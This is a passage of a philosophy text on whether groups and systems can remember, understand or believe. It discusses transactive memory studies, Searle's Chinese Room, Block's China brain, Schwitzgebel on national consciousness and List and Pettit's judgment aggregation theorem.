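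Everyone expected to be tested as a pair, but nobody was allowed to discuss the sentences. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the two members of each pair went to separate places and wrote down what they remembered. A pair's score was the number of items that at least one member recalled.

| | No topics assigned | Topics assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

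Without assigned topics, couples did better than strangers, although Wegner and colleagues admit that this result is not particularly robust. Assigning topics made the couples much worse. It made no statistically significant difference to the strangers. (A later passage in the paper gives the strangers' averages as 25.43 and 30.78, but the numbers in the table agree better with its other totals.)

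Wegner and colleagues conclude that the couples already had a way of dividing up knowledge, and that the new one interfered with it. On average, partners agreed about which of them knew more on 5.52 of the seven topics. Strangers, who compared themselves with a typical person of the opposite sex, agreed on 4.04, and guessing would have produced 3.5.

Couples without assigned topics scored higher than strangers because each partner remembered more. The scores do not show that couples divided the items more efficiently. Each partner recalled 18.90 items on average, which makes 37.80 per couple, counting duplicates. The average couple's score was 31.40, so about 6.4 items were on both lists. The same calculation for strangers gives about 5.0. When the experimenters assigned topics to couples, each partner remembered less, and Wegner and colleagues also say that the assigned topics harmed individual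 memory.

They also say that a couple's shared system can have "group mind" properties that cannot be traced to either partner, but they did not find any in their experiment. Their results fit the social manifestation thesis better, because how much someone remembered depended on whom she was with. But this support is weaker than it seems, because each person was alone when she wrote her list, and her partner may only have influenced what she paid attention to earlier. He would then be a cause of what she remembered, whereas Wilson's thesis requires him to be part of the remembering.

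### Three people who remember less than they could

To find out whether people bring back each other's memories, researchers have to let them recall things together. Weldon and Bellinger (1997), in *Collective Memory*, showed students 40 common items, such as a hammer and a snowman, half of them as pictures and half as words. The students rated either how clear each item looked or how pleasant it was, without knowing that a memory test would follow. Sixteen groups of three then worked together to recall as many items as possible, while the members of another 16 groups each wrote a list alone.

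The experimenters also pooled the lists of the three people who had worked alone, counting each item once. If one person remembers the hammer and the grapes, another the grapes and the snowman, and the third only the hammer, the pooled list has three items. Everyone had two attempts, and the averages over both were as follows.

| | Share of the 40 items recalled |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 28 per cent |
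| The best of three people working alone | 36 per cent |
| Three people working together | 48 per cent |
| Pooled lists of three people working alone | 57 per cent |

So three people remember more together than any one of them is likely to remember alone, but less than they would if they worked separately and combined their lists. Psychologists call this collaborative inhibition. One explanation is that people disrupt each other's memory searches. Someone who is going through the animals loses her place when another person calls out "sailboat". Weldon and Bellinger got the same result in a second experiment with a story, so the effect is not limited to lists of unrelated things.

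Collaborative inhibition does not count against group minds, since a group with a mind could have a poor memory. It does not count in favour of them either, even though the group's result differs from the sum of what its members can do. Six people carrying a piano down a narrow staircase also get in each other's way, and we can explain this by what each of them is doing. If interrupted searches explain collaborative inhibition, we can explain the group's recall in the same way. In that case, collaborative inhibition supports at most a version of the social manifestation thesis on which being in a group can make a person's memory worse.

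Another of their results gives more support to the idea of group minds. Groups seemed more likely than individuals to recall the same items next to each other on both attempts, which suggests that they had developed an order of their own. Weldon and Bellinger think that a new way of organizing the material may emerge when people work together. But the difference was only marginally significant, and each member could have remembered the order the group had used the first time. To show that the order belonged to the group alone, researchers would have to find that no member could reproduce it, or even recognize it, without the others.

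Couples and families may be better at remembering together than groups of students, because they know how to prompt each other, but the evidence is mixed. According to *Features of Successful and Unsuccessful Collaborative Memory Conversations in Long-Married Couples*, even people who are close do not always benefit from it.

### A toy left in the car

Adults can already remember things by themselves before they join a group. In *Genesis of Higher Mental Functions*, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1931) argued that children develop in the opposite order, with every higher mental function appearing first between people and then within the child. By higher functions he meant abilities that depend on culture, such as deliberate attention, logical memory and forming concepts.

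Vygotsky's example is pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away, and his hand stays in the air with the fingers stretched towards it. He is only trying to grasp it, but his mother takes him to be pointing and fetches it for him. In time he directs the movement at her, and it becomes shorter because he no longer tries to reach the object. Vygotsky concludes that the child is the last person to recognize his own gesture. Similarly, he believes children learn to think a question over by arguing with each other.

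A common example for memory is a girl who has lost a toy and asks her father for help. She can't remember where she last saw it. He asks whether she had it in her bedroom, in the garden or at a friend's house, and she says no to each. When he asks about the car, she says she thinks so, and she finds the toy there. Her father didn't know where it was, and she couldn't have worked it out without his questions. A few years later, she may be able to ask herself the same questions. Families have many conversations broadly like this. Edwards and Middleton (1988), in *Conversational Remembering and Family Relationships*, analysed recordings that mothers made at home while looking through family photographs with their children, aged two to six, and talking about their shared past.

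The girl, rather than the pair, remembers that she left the toy in the car, even though her father does the searching and she recognizes the answer. She was there when it happened, whereas he has just learned about it from her. If he later tells his wife that he remembers where their daughter left the toy, he means that he remembers what the girl told him. The social manifestation thesis describes the case well, because the girl could remember only with her father there to ask the questions.

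Someone who accepts the extended mind thesis could add that her father's questions are part of her remembering, as they would be if she asked them silently. Vygotsky's view gives this claim doubtful support. He says that moving a function inward changes its structure, so what the girl later does by herself need not be the same process as the earlier conversation. His law is also about where an ability comes from. She may have learned to search her memory from her father and still not need him or anyone else to do it at thirty.

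A baby who reaches for things but doesn't yet point is a harder case for the social manifestation thesis, because his gesture seems to have a meaning before he means anything by it. But his mother believes that he wants what he is reaching for, and she is usually right, so we don't need to suppose that the two of them mean something as a pair.

### Remembering a speed and believing that it is right

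"The cockpit remembers the speed" sounds odd at first but natural after one has read Hutchins, while "The cockpit believes that the speed is right" still sounds wrong. This is partly because we already use "remember" for mere storage, as when we say that a phone remembers a password without implying that it has a mind. "Believe" has no such everyday use, and someone who says that her phone thinks she is in Belgium is usually joking or complaining.

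How a sentence sounds is weak evidence, but the sentences also differ in meaning. Hutchins says the cockpit remembers its *speeds*, as one might remember a number or a tune. Remembering *that* something is the case is more demanding. If Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, we normally assume she believes it is there. So if the cockpit remembered that 177 knots was the minimum speed with slats only, it would presumably believe this too. Anyone who finds it implausible that the cockpit has this belief should conclude that it remembers the speed only in the less demanding sense.

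Suppose the markers are in place, but both pilots begin to doubt them because the aircraft feels heavier than it should. The marker at 177 hasn't moved, and the card is still open at 122,000 pounds. In Hutchins's sense, the cockpit remembers the speed as well as it did before. But it would be strange to say that the cockpit still believes the speed is right, since nobody now relies on the marker and Paul is already checking the weight again. Believing that a speed is correct requires something to treat it as correct, which storing it does not.

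Whatever treats the speed as correct must also be able to stop doing so for a reason. If Paul finds that the aircraft weighs 132,000 pounds, he should see that he used the wrong card, that all the markers may be wrong and that they have been flying too close to a stall. The cockpit is well designed for catching such mistakes, because each card shows the weight it applies to and crews normally put it just below the display of the aircraft's weight. But Paul, rather than the card or the display, draws the conclusion from the difference between the two weights, and Marta draws it too once he tells her.

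Someone who thinks the cockpit has a belief could reply that Paul is part of the cockpit, so the cockpit draws the conclusion when he does, just as a person draws a conclusion with her brain. But Paul, unlike a neuron, has beliefs about aircraft. Once we know what he and Marta believe and how the instruments work, attributing a further belief to the cockpit does not help us predict or explain anything.

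An interpretivist should therefore hesitate to attribute the belief to the cockpit, even though she doesn't care what a believer is made of. A representationalist can accept that the marker represents a speed, but will ask whether the cockpit uses it in reasoning apart from the pilots' own reasoning. A dispositionalist will have difficulty attributing the belief to the cockpit because most of the typical reactions belong to a pilot. Marta would be surprised to find the marker at 187, and she is the one who says the markers are correct.

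Some groups could still have beliefs. As with Hana and her chatbot, the case for attributing a belief to the group would be stronger if the group held a view that its members did not.

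## A man who answers in Chinese from a rulebook: whether the part or the whole understands

In the cockpit, anything the crew seemed to believe was something Paul or Marta already believed. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) describes a case where the only person present clearly doesn't understand what is going on, so if anything there understands, it must be the system that contains him.

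Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, although he knows no Chinese. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first by their shapes alone. A third batch arrives with more rules, which tell him what characters to hand back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back the answers.

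Searle's thought experiment imitates a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about things a story leaves unsaid. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying, and the program is asked whether he ate it. Using the rulebook, Searle answers such questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker would, but he has no idea that anyone ordered a hamburger.

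1. The man in the room follows the same program as a computer that answers questions in Chinese.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. The computer has nothing relevant to understanding that he lacks.
4. So following the program is not enough for understanding.

Searle directs this argument at what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. It also counts against versions of functionalism that identify mental states with the states of a program.

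The third premise is the doubtful one. The man does the work of a computer's processor, which is only one part of the computer, along with the rules and the stored characters. If we conclude that the computer doesn't understand because the man doesn't, we assume that a whole lacks whatever its most active part lacks. That is false of many properties, including weight, since a swarm of bees can weigh as much as a cat even though no single bee does.

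### The systems reply and the memorised rulebook

The objection Searle calls the systems reply, which he heard at Berkeley, is that the man doesn't understand the story but the system made up of the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes it as the charge that Searle makes us look at the wrong agent. The reply goes further than anything Clark and Chalmers say about Otto, who can himself believe what is written in his notebook because he understands it when he reads it. Since the man in the room can't read the Chinese, defenders of the reply have to attribute the understanding to the whole room.

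Searle finds it hard to take seriously the idea that a man and some bits of paper could understand Chinese together when the man alone does not. He replies that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the matching in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the man, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either, because it would be only a part of the man.

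This time the inference runs from the whole to the part, and assumes that if something inside a man understood Chinese, he would too. But a pregnant woman can be awake while the baby inside her is asleep, so a person need not share the mental properties of something inside her. Searle could answer that a baby is a separate organism, and that nobody has shown there is a second subject inside the man. This is fair, but it means memorising the rules doesn't settle the matter by itself.

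Some defenders of the systems reply say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. If somebody asks him in English whether the customer ate the hamburger, he says he doesn't know which customer they mean, but if they ask him in Chinese, he writes characters that mean "no". If there is only one believer, he both has a view on the matter and has none. These defenders avoid this contradiction by assuming that one body can contain more than one believer.

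Searle replies that the two subsystems are not remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that is what the *man* knows about the characters. If there were a second subject, it would presumably be as unaware of the rules as Searle is of his own neurons firing. Searle also says that the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one, since the man follows rules written in English. This shows that the Chinese subsystem depends on the man's English, but not that it has no understanding of its own.

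Searle's complaint that the systems reply begs the question is stronger. The only reason to suppose that a second subsystem understands is that a program produces the right answers, and he disputes that this is a good enough reason. He adds that a stomach also processes information, under some description, and nobody thinks it understands anything. An interpretivist can respond that attributing beliefs helps us predict the Chinese answers but doesn't help us predict digestion. For example, a questioner can predict the next answer better by supposing that the writer of the answers thinks the customer in the story left hungry. Searle would say that this difference depends on the observer, and he thinks a science of the mind needs a difference in the systems themselves.

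### Giving the room a body

A functionalist can also reply that no state of the room has the full role of a belief about hamburgers. Lewis's platitudes connect beliefs with seeing rain and taking umbrellas, but the room only exchanges pieces of paper, and nothing in it causes anyone to order a hamburger or send one back.

Searle imagines a robot in which some of the Chinese characters come from a television camera and others control its arms and legs. The man inside it still matches shapes and doesn't know there is a robot. He doesn't see what is in front of the camera or intend to move the arms, and Searle concludes that nothing else does either. But the man is only a part of the robot, so Searle is again inferring that the whole lacks something because a part lacks it.

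Searle admits that if we met a robot that behaved just like a human being, we could not help attributing a mind to it, but he thinks we would stop once we learned that a formal program explained everything it did. In his view, a system needs the brain's power to cause understanding, and copying the pattern of the brain's activity is not enough. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes whose connections match those in a Chinese speaker's brain. Neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Searle allows that Martians with different chemistry might have the necessary powers. He thinks this is a question for science, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He doesn't say which of the brain's powers matter, so it is difficult to judge whether a robot could have them.

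### A nation in place of a brain

Readers may be tempted to look for the understanding in the man, because he does all the work. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) divides the work among so many people that nobody would expect to find the system's thoughts in any one of them. It begins with a body that looks human but has little men in its head. Nerves from the senses switch on lights, buttons work the muscles, and a card on the wall shows a letter. One man's whole job is to wait until the card shows G and light 17 comes on, then press button 191 and change the card to M. Together the men carry out a complete table of such instructions, which describes how a particular human being works.

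Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, who numbered a billion at the time. Each has a two-way radio, satellites display the letters, and for one hour the nation controls the body. Philosophers often describe the citizens as playing the roles of neurons, but in Block's version each carries out one line of the table. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports an objection by Paul and Patricia Churchland that an adequate table would take at least 10^30,000,000 people, more than anyone could comprehend. The example is easier to imagine if the citizens stand in for neurons. A human brain has about 10¹¹ of them, so each of a billion people would play about a hundred.

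Suppose the nation takes over from Inga's brain for an hour, and somebody steps on her foot. Her body yells and hops. No citizen feels pain, and Block thinks there is at least some doubt whether the system does. If the system plays every role that Inga's brain did but feels nothing, then being in pain is more than being in a state with the right role. Block calls this the absent qualia argument, after qualia, which are the felt qualities of experiences.

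Block admits that such intuitions are unreliable, since a lump of grey tissue doesn't look capable of feeling either. But we know from our own case that brains can feel, and we know nothing similar about nations. He also argues that we needn't suppose the system is in pain to explain the yell, because its designers made it to yell as we do. This argument is less convincing, because the design explains only why the system tends to yell when hurt. To explain why it yelled at that moment, we have to mention the state that the injury caused.

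Block concludes that beliefs depend on functional organization more closely than qualia do. He imagines identical twins, one of whom has lenses fitted at birth that swap red and green. By the age of 21, both call grass green and stop at red lights, and they match functionally, yet grass may look to one as fire engines look to the other. Nothing similar seems possible for beliefs. If one person believes that the museum is open and the café is shut, and another believes the reverse, they would act differently in some situation. Block even sees good reason to attribute some mental states to a system of little men that works like human psychology. If one of the men has stored something like a sentence, and the system uses it as we use a memory, we may have reason to say that the system remembers.

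He limits this to states that don't depend on the past or the surroundings. An exact copy of Block made this morning would not remember his bar mitzvah, because it never had one. So a system that matched Inga's brain for an hour wouldn't necessarily have all her beliefs.

With that restriction, the nation, unlike the cockpit, provides a case of a belief that none of the people involved holds. Inga's body can walk to 53rd Street because of a belief about the museum, even though most citizens may never have heard of it. But the nation has replaced only her brain. If her brain was not the believer, the nation isn't either, and a functionalist should attribute the belief to the body and the nation together.

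### Putnam's ban

Putnam had tried to rule out such cases in advance. When he proposed in the 1960s that pain is a functional state, he stipulated that nothing that can feel pain divides into parts that each have the kind of organization pain requires. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing that feels pain. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, complains that Putnam offers no argument for this restriction and that it is an odd exception for a functionalist to make.

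The ban is also hard to formulate. Block points out that if the ban applies only when *all* the parts have minds, it doesn't exclude his nation, because the body that the nation controls has parts without minds. If the ban applies when *any* part has a mind, it implies that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites can't feel pain. A third version excludes only wholes whose organization depends on parts with minds.

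As a counterexample to the third version, Block imagines a region of space inhabited by people smaller than electrons. They build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them to imitate oxygen, carbon and other elements. A human colonist arrives, grows food there and breathes the air. Within a few years, her body consists mostly of spaceships. Her synapses work just as they did, and it is hard to believe that she has stopped feeling pain. Block concludes that what matters is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. The tiny crews imitate particles, which leaves the colonist's psychology unchanged, whereas the citizens of China take the place of a psychology.

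The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed a different ban, under which, when one system that integrates information contains another, only the one that integrates the most is conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that a big enough election, with enough questions on the ballot, could then make every voter lose consciousness at once. A single postal vote might be enough to cause this, even though nobody's behaviour would change.

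### Is the United States conscious?

Schwitzgebel argues that a materialist who gives up such bans should expect some groups of people to be conscious. He imagines a species that looks like woolly mammoths, talks to us, joins our companies and loves Shakespeare. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and none of the insects knows anything about Shakespeare. He thinks a materialist should accept that these animals are conscious, because denying it would be prejudice against unfamiliar bodies. The materialist probably also accepts that rabbits are conscious. If both are, consciousness requires neither a single compact brain nor much intelligence, and Schwitzgebel asks what the United States lacks that would prevent it from being conscious.

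It doesn't seem to lack information. A brain's 10¹¹ neurons have about a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in each eye. If one three-hundredth of what stimulates those cells comes from other people in the relevant way, we get

3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴

The match is exact only if the fraction chosen is one three-hundredth, and Schwitzgebel concedes that people pay attention to very little of what they see. He also accepts that quantity isn't enough, since a huge download is not conscious. But the country pursues goals and keeps track of itself. Its army goes around mountains, its census counts the population, and it watches for asteroids that might hit the Earth.

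David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities may come mostly from individual people's abilities and only a little from how those people are connected. For example, a mammoth steered by two intelligent creatures talking inside its hump would hardly have a mind of its own. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's visual system may detect a snake largely by itself before passing on the result. He adds that 300 million people exchanging vast amounts of information are not much like two creatures talking.

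The comparison with the rabbit may work for consciousness, but it is less helpful for belief. We need not say that the rabbit's visual system believes there is a snake. But the astronomer who spots an asteroid does believe that it is coming, as do the officials she telephones, and their beliefs explain what the country does next.

François Kammerer, in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), defends a more limited ban that fits this thought. Roughly, a group is not conscious if the only reason it acts as though it were is that some of its members consciously represent the group. This rule does not exclude the mammoths, since their insects know nothing about mammoths. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies by imagining Leo, who manages the video feeds through which a conscious group sees part of an ocean trench.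 On Wednesday Leo is depressed and keeps working only because he thinks of the group and feels obliged to it. By Thursday he has cheered up and works without that thought. Kammerer's rule seems to imply that the group went blind on Wednesday and recovered on Thursday, though its behaviour never changed.

Schwitzgebel also argues that explanations in terms of the group are often simpler. We can say that an army landed at a certain beach because the beach offered the clearest route to the capital, while listing the motives of every general and private would take far longer. But this explanation works because the people who planned the landing believed that the route was the clearest, so it may only be a shorter way of talking about them.

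Schwitzgebel is unsure whether his argument is a reason to think the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to explain why it isn't, or a warning against general theories of the mind.

### Does the brain believe anything?

People also make the opposite mistake and credit a part with what belongs to the whole, as if an aeroplane's engines flew rather than the aeroplane. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, argue that neuroscientists make this mistake when they write that the brain thinks, knows or decides. They call it the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

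They accept that some of a person's properties also belong to her parts, since her leg can hurt, so they need to explain why belief is different. They point to the behaviour that justifies us in attributing beliefs. A little girl who sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it thinks the cat is there. Her brain cannot toddle, look under the sofa or be puzzled when the cat is not there.

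One of Block's examples challenges this. He imagines that surgeons can remove people's brains for cleaning and keep them connected to their bodies by radio. If an accident destroys a woman's body during the cleaning, her brain may still have nearly all her beliefs, though it can't walk. But we needn't say that a part of her now has these beliefs. Sydney Shoemaker suggested to Block that such a brain is like an amputee who has lost every other part of her body. On that view, the believer is still the woman.

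Daniel Dennett had drawn a related distinction in 1969, between explaining what someone does by her pains, beliefs and reasons (the personal level) and describing the mechanisms in her brain that make this possible (the subpersonal level). He wrote that being in pain is not a property of the brain. The Metapsychology book review *Neuroscience and Philosophy* notes his claim that he helped to develop the criticism that Bennett and Hacker make of him. Bennett and Hacker deny that it is the same criticism. Dennett denied that pain is a property of the brain because pains, unlike brain processes, are not mechanical. But a clock keeps time by purely mechanical means, and what keeps time is still the whole clock, not one of its wheels.

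Dennett agrees that no part of a brain has fully fledged beliefs, but he thinks a part can "sort of believe" that a door ahead is open, as a small child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, describes the broader method as taking the intentional stance towards the brain and attributing simpler and simpler psychological properties to its parts. Bennett and Hacker answer that the child can at least say "Daddy is a doctor" and point to his office. In their view, a brain sort of believes things only in the way it is sort of an ocean because it has waves.

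The joke is unfair to Dennett if researchers learn something from the extended use. Saying that a brain region "sort of believes" the door is open could mean that the region responds to open doors and normally guides the woman through them, and that she would bump into door frames if a stroke damaged it. Physicists extended the word "current" from rivers to electricity with good results. *The Nonsense View*, a chapter of Carrie Figdor's *Pieces of Mind* (2018), argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards, and that neuroscientists who know of it don't accept it. But even if the new use is legitimate, it doesn't give us a second believer inside the woman. Unlike her, the region has no wish to leave the room and no opinion about what is on the other side of the door.

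### From the role to the believer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a mental state's kind depends on its role in the system it belongs to, and then that an *individual* is in pain when she is in a state with the role that defines pain. This step from system to individual can fail, which is easy to miss because the usual example is a person. When Inga walks to the museum, the state that guides her plays its role in her brain, in Inga and in Manhattan, since each larger system includes whatever part of the process happens in the smaller one. But Inga's believing that the museum is on 53rd Street does not mean that Manhattan believes it.

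We therefore need a way to choose among nested systems. The role connects the belief with perceiving and acting, which suggests that the believer should be the system that does this perceiving and acting. Inga reads the street signs and crosses the road, while her brain and Manhattan do neither.

A system credited with a belief should also have enough other beliefs and desires for that belief to combine with. Searle's man with the memorised rulebook doesn't give us much reason to count a second believer, because his Chinese answers serve no wishes except his own wish to follow the rules. We would have more reason to count one if the answers expressed a steady longing to move to the coast for years, and the robot eventually carried him there against his will. If a member of the system already believes the same thing, and her belief explains what the system does, we need a further reason to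 attribute the belief to the system as well.

Philosophers disagree about whether anything else is necessary. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar orders the main views by how much they require. He tests them on a body controlled by a computer that follows a set of spreadsheets, a case adapted from another of Block's examples. The computer finds the current state of the senses in one column, reads the matching movement from the next, and opens the sheet named in the third. The sheets are so complete that the body behaves exactly as it did with its own brain. The table applies the same views to a nation that copies Inga's brain neuron by neuron.

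| View | What a mind like ours requires | Do the spreadsheets provide it? | Does the nation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | The same dispositions to behave | Yes | Yes |
| Input-output functionalism | A natural or artificial brain whose outputs depend on its inputs in the same way | Yes | Yes |
| Mainstream functionalism | The same internal organization as well | No | Yes |
| Organicism | A biological organism | No | No |

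Pelczar defends a form of input-output functionalism and thinks that a robot with the right inputs and outputs could believe that voles are mammals, whatever happened in between. He counts Lewis as an ally, but Lewis's definition requires separate states, such as b and d in the theory of rain and umbrellas, that produce behaviour by acting together. The spreadsheets probably contain none, since each row only dictates a movement and the next sheet. The nation does contain them if it copies Inga's brain closely enough. Someone who still denies that the nation gives her body any beliefs has to name something in neurons that believing requires and radios can't supply, and we can't learn what that would be from Searle's water pipes or Block's twins.

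## A court of three judges: what a group believes

Unlike the citizens of Block's nation, who needn't know what they are doing together, judges know and can explain every step of their reasoning. Yet a court can reach a conclusion that most of its judges reject. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) discusses an example from legal scholars.

Suppose a homeowner sues a roofer for breach of contract. By law, the roofer is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. The three judges answer as follows.

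| | Was there a valid contract? | Was his conduct a breach? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, including Judge 3, who thinks the roofer did what a contract of this kind forbids but that this one was never valid. If the court votes only on the conclusion, the roofer wins two to one. If it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion that follows, he loses. If it decides all three questions by majority vote, it declares that there was a valid contract, that he breached it and that he is not liable.

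A group can even commit itself to something that none of its members accepts. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and they can all bear the loss of pay. One worker doubts that the danger is serious, another that the guard would work, and the third that they can bear the loss. So all three oppose buying the guard, but a majority of two to one accepts each premise.

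### Why other voting rules don't help

List and Pettit prove that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least four propositions: P, Q, "P and Q", and "not both P and Q". They want the judgments of each member, and of the group, to meet three standards. Judgments are complete if, for every proposition under discussion, they include either it or its negation. They are consistent if they never include both a proposition and its negation, and deductively closed if they include every proposition under discussion that follows from them. A voting rule takes the members' judgments and returns a set of judgments for the group. List and Pettit state three conditions on such a rule.

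1. Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments meet the three standards.
2. Anonymity: the result stays the same if members exchange their judgments with one another, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
3. Systematicity: the rule treats all propositions alike. If exactly the same members accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither, and it settles every proposition in the same way whatever the members happen to think.

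The theorem is that no rule can satisfy all three conditions and always give the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The judges' votes show why this holds for a group of three. Let P be the proposition that there was a valid contract, and Q the proposition that the roofer's conduct was a breach. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of judges who accept a proposition can matter, so the court must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it has rejected "not both P and Q", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". Deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which it has rejected.

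A group can avoid this result only by dropping one of the conditions. It can drop anonymity and let one member decide. It can drop completeness and require unanimity, but then this court would have no view on any of the questions. It can do without universal domain if its members can be arranged in a row so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then gives the group the opinions of the person in the middle. These judges can't be arranged that way. The answers about the contract and the breach would require Judge 1 to be in the middle, but she accepts liability and the judges on either side of her reject it.

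Voting on the premises gives up systematicity, because the court settles liability differently from the other two questions. List and Pettit consider this workable when members agree on what the premises are. Members may disagree about that, since a group could instead keep the majority view against liability and conclude that the majority must be wrong about one of the premises.

### From a ruling to a belief

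A group that always reasons from its premises can therefore hold a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit think this affects any group that has to stand by its past decisions. They imagine a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it has also ruled out borrowing, it must either make the cuts or go back on an earlier promise, whatever most members want.

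In later work, List and Pettit treat some groups as agents with beliefs and desires of their own. According to Rupert's *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (2019), they define an agent as anything that has representational and motivational states and can combine them to act on its surroundings. The theorem shows that a group's view can differ from that of most members on the same question, but not that a court or a party meets this definition. Many collective results differ from the majority's view without belonging to another mind. For example, a party can win most of the seats in a parliament with fewer votes than its rival, and nobody infers that the electorate has a political opinion that differs from the voters'. The court's ruling likewise depends only on the judges' answers and the rule for combining them.

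The court's actions after the vote give us more reason to speak of belief. The court orders the roofer to pay, and relies on its ruling when a similar case comes up. The ruling combines with other rulings to produce new decisions, much as a belief combines with other beliefs. But in one respect the ruling is more like Ines's office of treasurer than a belief, because even if nobody ever enforced or cited it, it would still be the court's ruling until another court overturned it.

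### A department and its bowling team

Summativism is the view that a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. It fits some everyday remarks well. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic summativism about group belief*, collects examples from the internet. In one, almost half the Russian population believes they would struggle to survive without government assistance. This is plainly about what individual Russians think. In another, BP's board believes an agreement is in the company's best interest, which might be about more than how many board members believe it.

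One problem for summativism is that the same people can belong to several groups. Pagano (2023), in *Functionalism, Pluralities, and Groups*, describes a philosophy department whose members also make up a bowling team. If they all think students should take a course in logic, summativism implies that the bowling team believes this too. A summativist could avoid this by requiring that members hold the belief for reasons connected with the group. Shokri (2025) proposes something similar in *Group Belief*. His account isn't summative, but it still requires a sufficient majority of members to believe the proposition, and adds conditions he calls commonality, mutuality and group-based considerations.

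A harder problem is that a group may seem not to believe something that every member believes. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When do groups know* gives the example of a jury that sets hearsay aside. Suppose the jurors all hear a witness repeat what a neighbour told her, and it convinces them that the defendant is guilty. The rules forbid them to rely on hearsay, and the rest of the evidence is thin, so they acquit him. Each juror believes he is guilty, but it sounds wrong to say the jury does.

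A summativist can reply that the jury does believe it, and that a verdict is not a statement of belief. She would similarly have to say that the court believes the roofer is not liable but rules that he is. This is consistent, but it makes a court's beliefs almost irrelevant to what it does.

### A company that lies about cigarettes

Margaret Gilbert's account ties a group's belief more closely to its public position. She holds that a group believes something if and only if its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. To believe something as a body is to act together, as far as possible, like a single person who believes it. In a large organization, only the members with the authority to settle such matters need to take part in the commitment.

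Suppose the committee of Ines's gardening club agrees that the soil is too acid for roses. Ines has doubts but lets the decision stand. If she then tells a new member that roses will do well there, the others can fairly complain, unless she makes clear she is speaking only for herself. She can't release herself from the committee's commitment to that view by changing her mind, because she did not make it alone. On Gilbert's view, the club believes that the soil is too acid, even if everyone on the committee privately shares Ines's doubts. Likewise, if the judges have committed themselves to whatever follows from their votes on the premises, the court believes that conclusion, even if every judge privately doubts it.

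Jennifer Lackey's example of a tobacco company is a serious objection to this. In a version on Oxford University Press's blog, slightly fictionalized from a real case, everyone on the board of Philip Morris knows and believes the evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because so much money is at stake, they jointly accept an official company position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor bad for one's health. The company prints this in its advertisements and defends it against critics.

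The company is clearly lying, and a group lies only if it states something it believes to be false. But if the board's agreement is enough to make the company believe that smoking is harmless, its advertisements are sincere and merely mistaken. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Lackey's *The Epistemology of Groups* finds this objection compelling. It adds that Gilbert's kind of account also can't explain group bullshit, in which a group doesn't care whether what it says is true.

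Gilbert could answer that the directors have committed themselves only to *saying* that smoking is harmless. If they were committed to believing it as a body, they would also have to rely on it when they met in private, for example by refusing to set aside money for lawsuits from smokers with cancer. This is a good answer, but it means we have to look at how the company does business to tell which commitment its directors have made. A related worry is that people can decide to commit themselves in return for a bribe, but nobody can decide to believe something for that reason.

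Lackey's own account ties the group's belief to its members' beliefs again. A group believes something if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and the grounds of their beliefs don't seriously conflict when put together. Three directors of a bakery might all expect sales to rise, one because a rival shop is closing and another because that shop is expanding and will bring more people to the street. Their conflicting grounds give the bakery no coherent basis for planning, so Lackey would deny that the bakery believes sales will rise.

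This gives the right result for the tobacco company, because the directors all believe that smoking is harmful and presumably rely on the same research. But the jury is a problem for Lackey, as it is for the summativist. The jurors all think, on the same grounds, that the defendant is guilty, so her conditions seem to be met. Since nobody in the workers' company thinks they should buy the guard, she also has to say that the company buys it without believing that it should.

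### Interpreting a group

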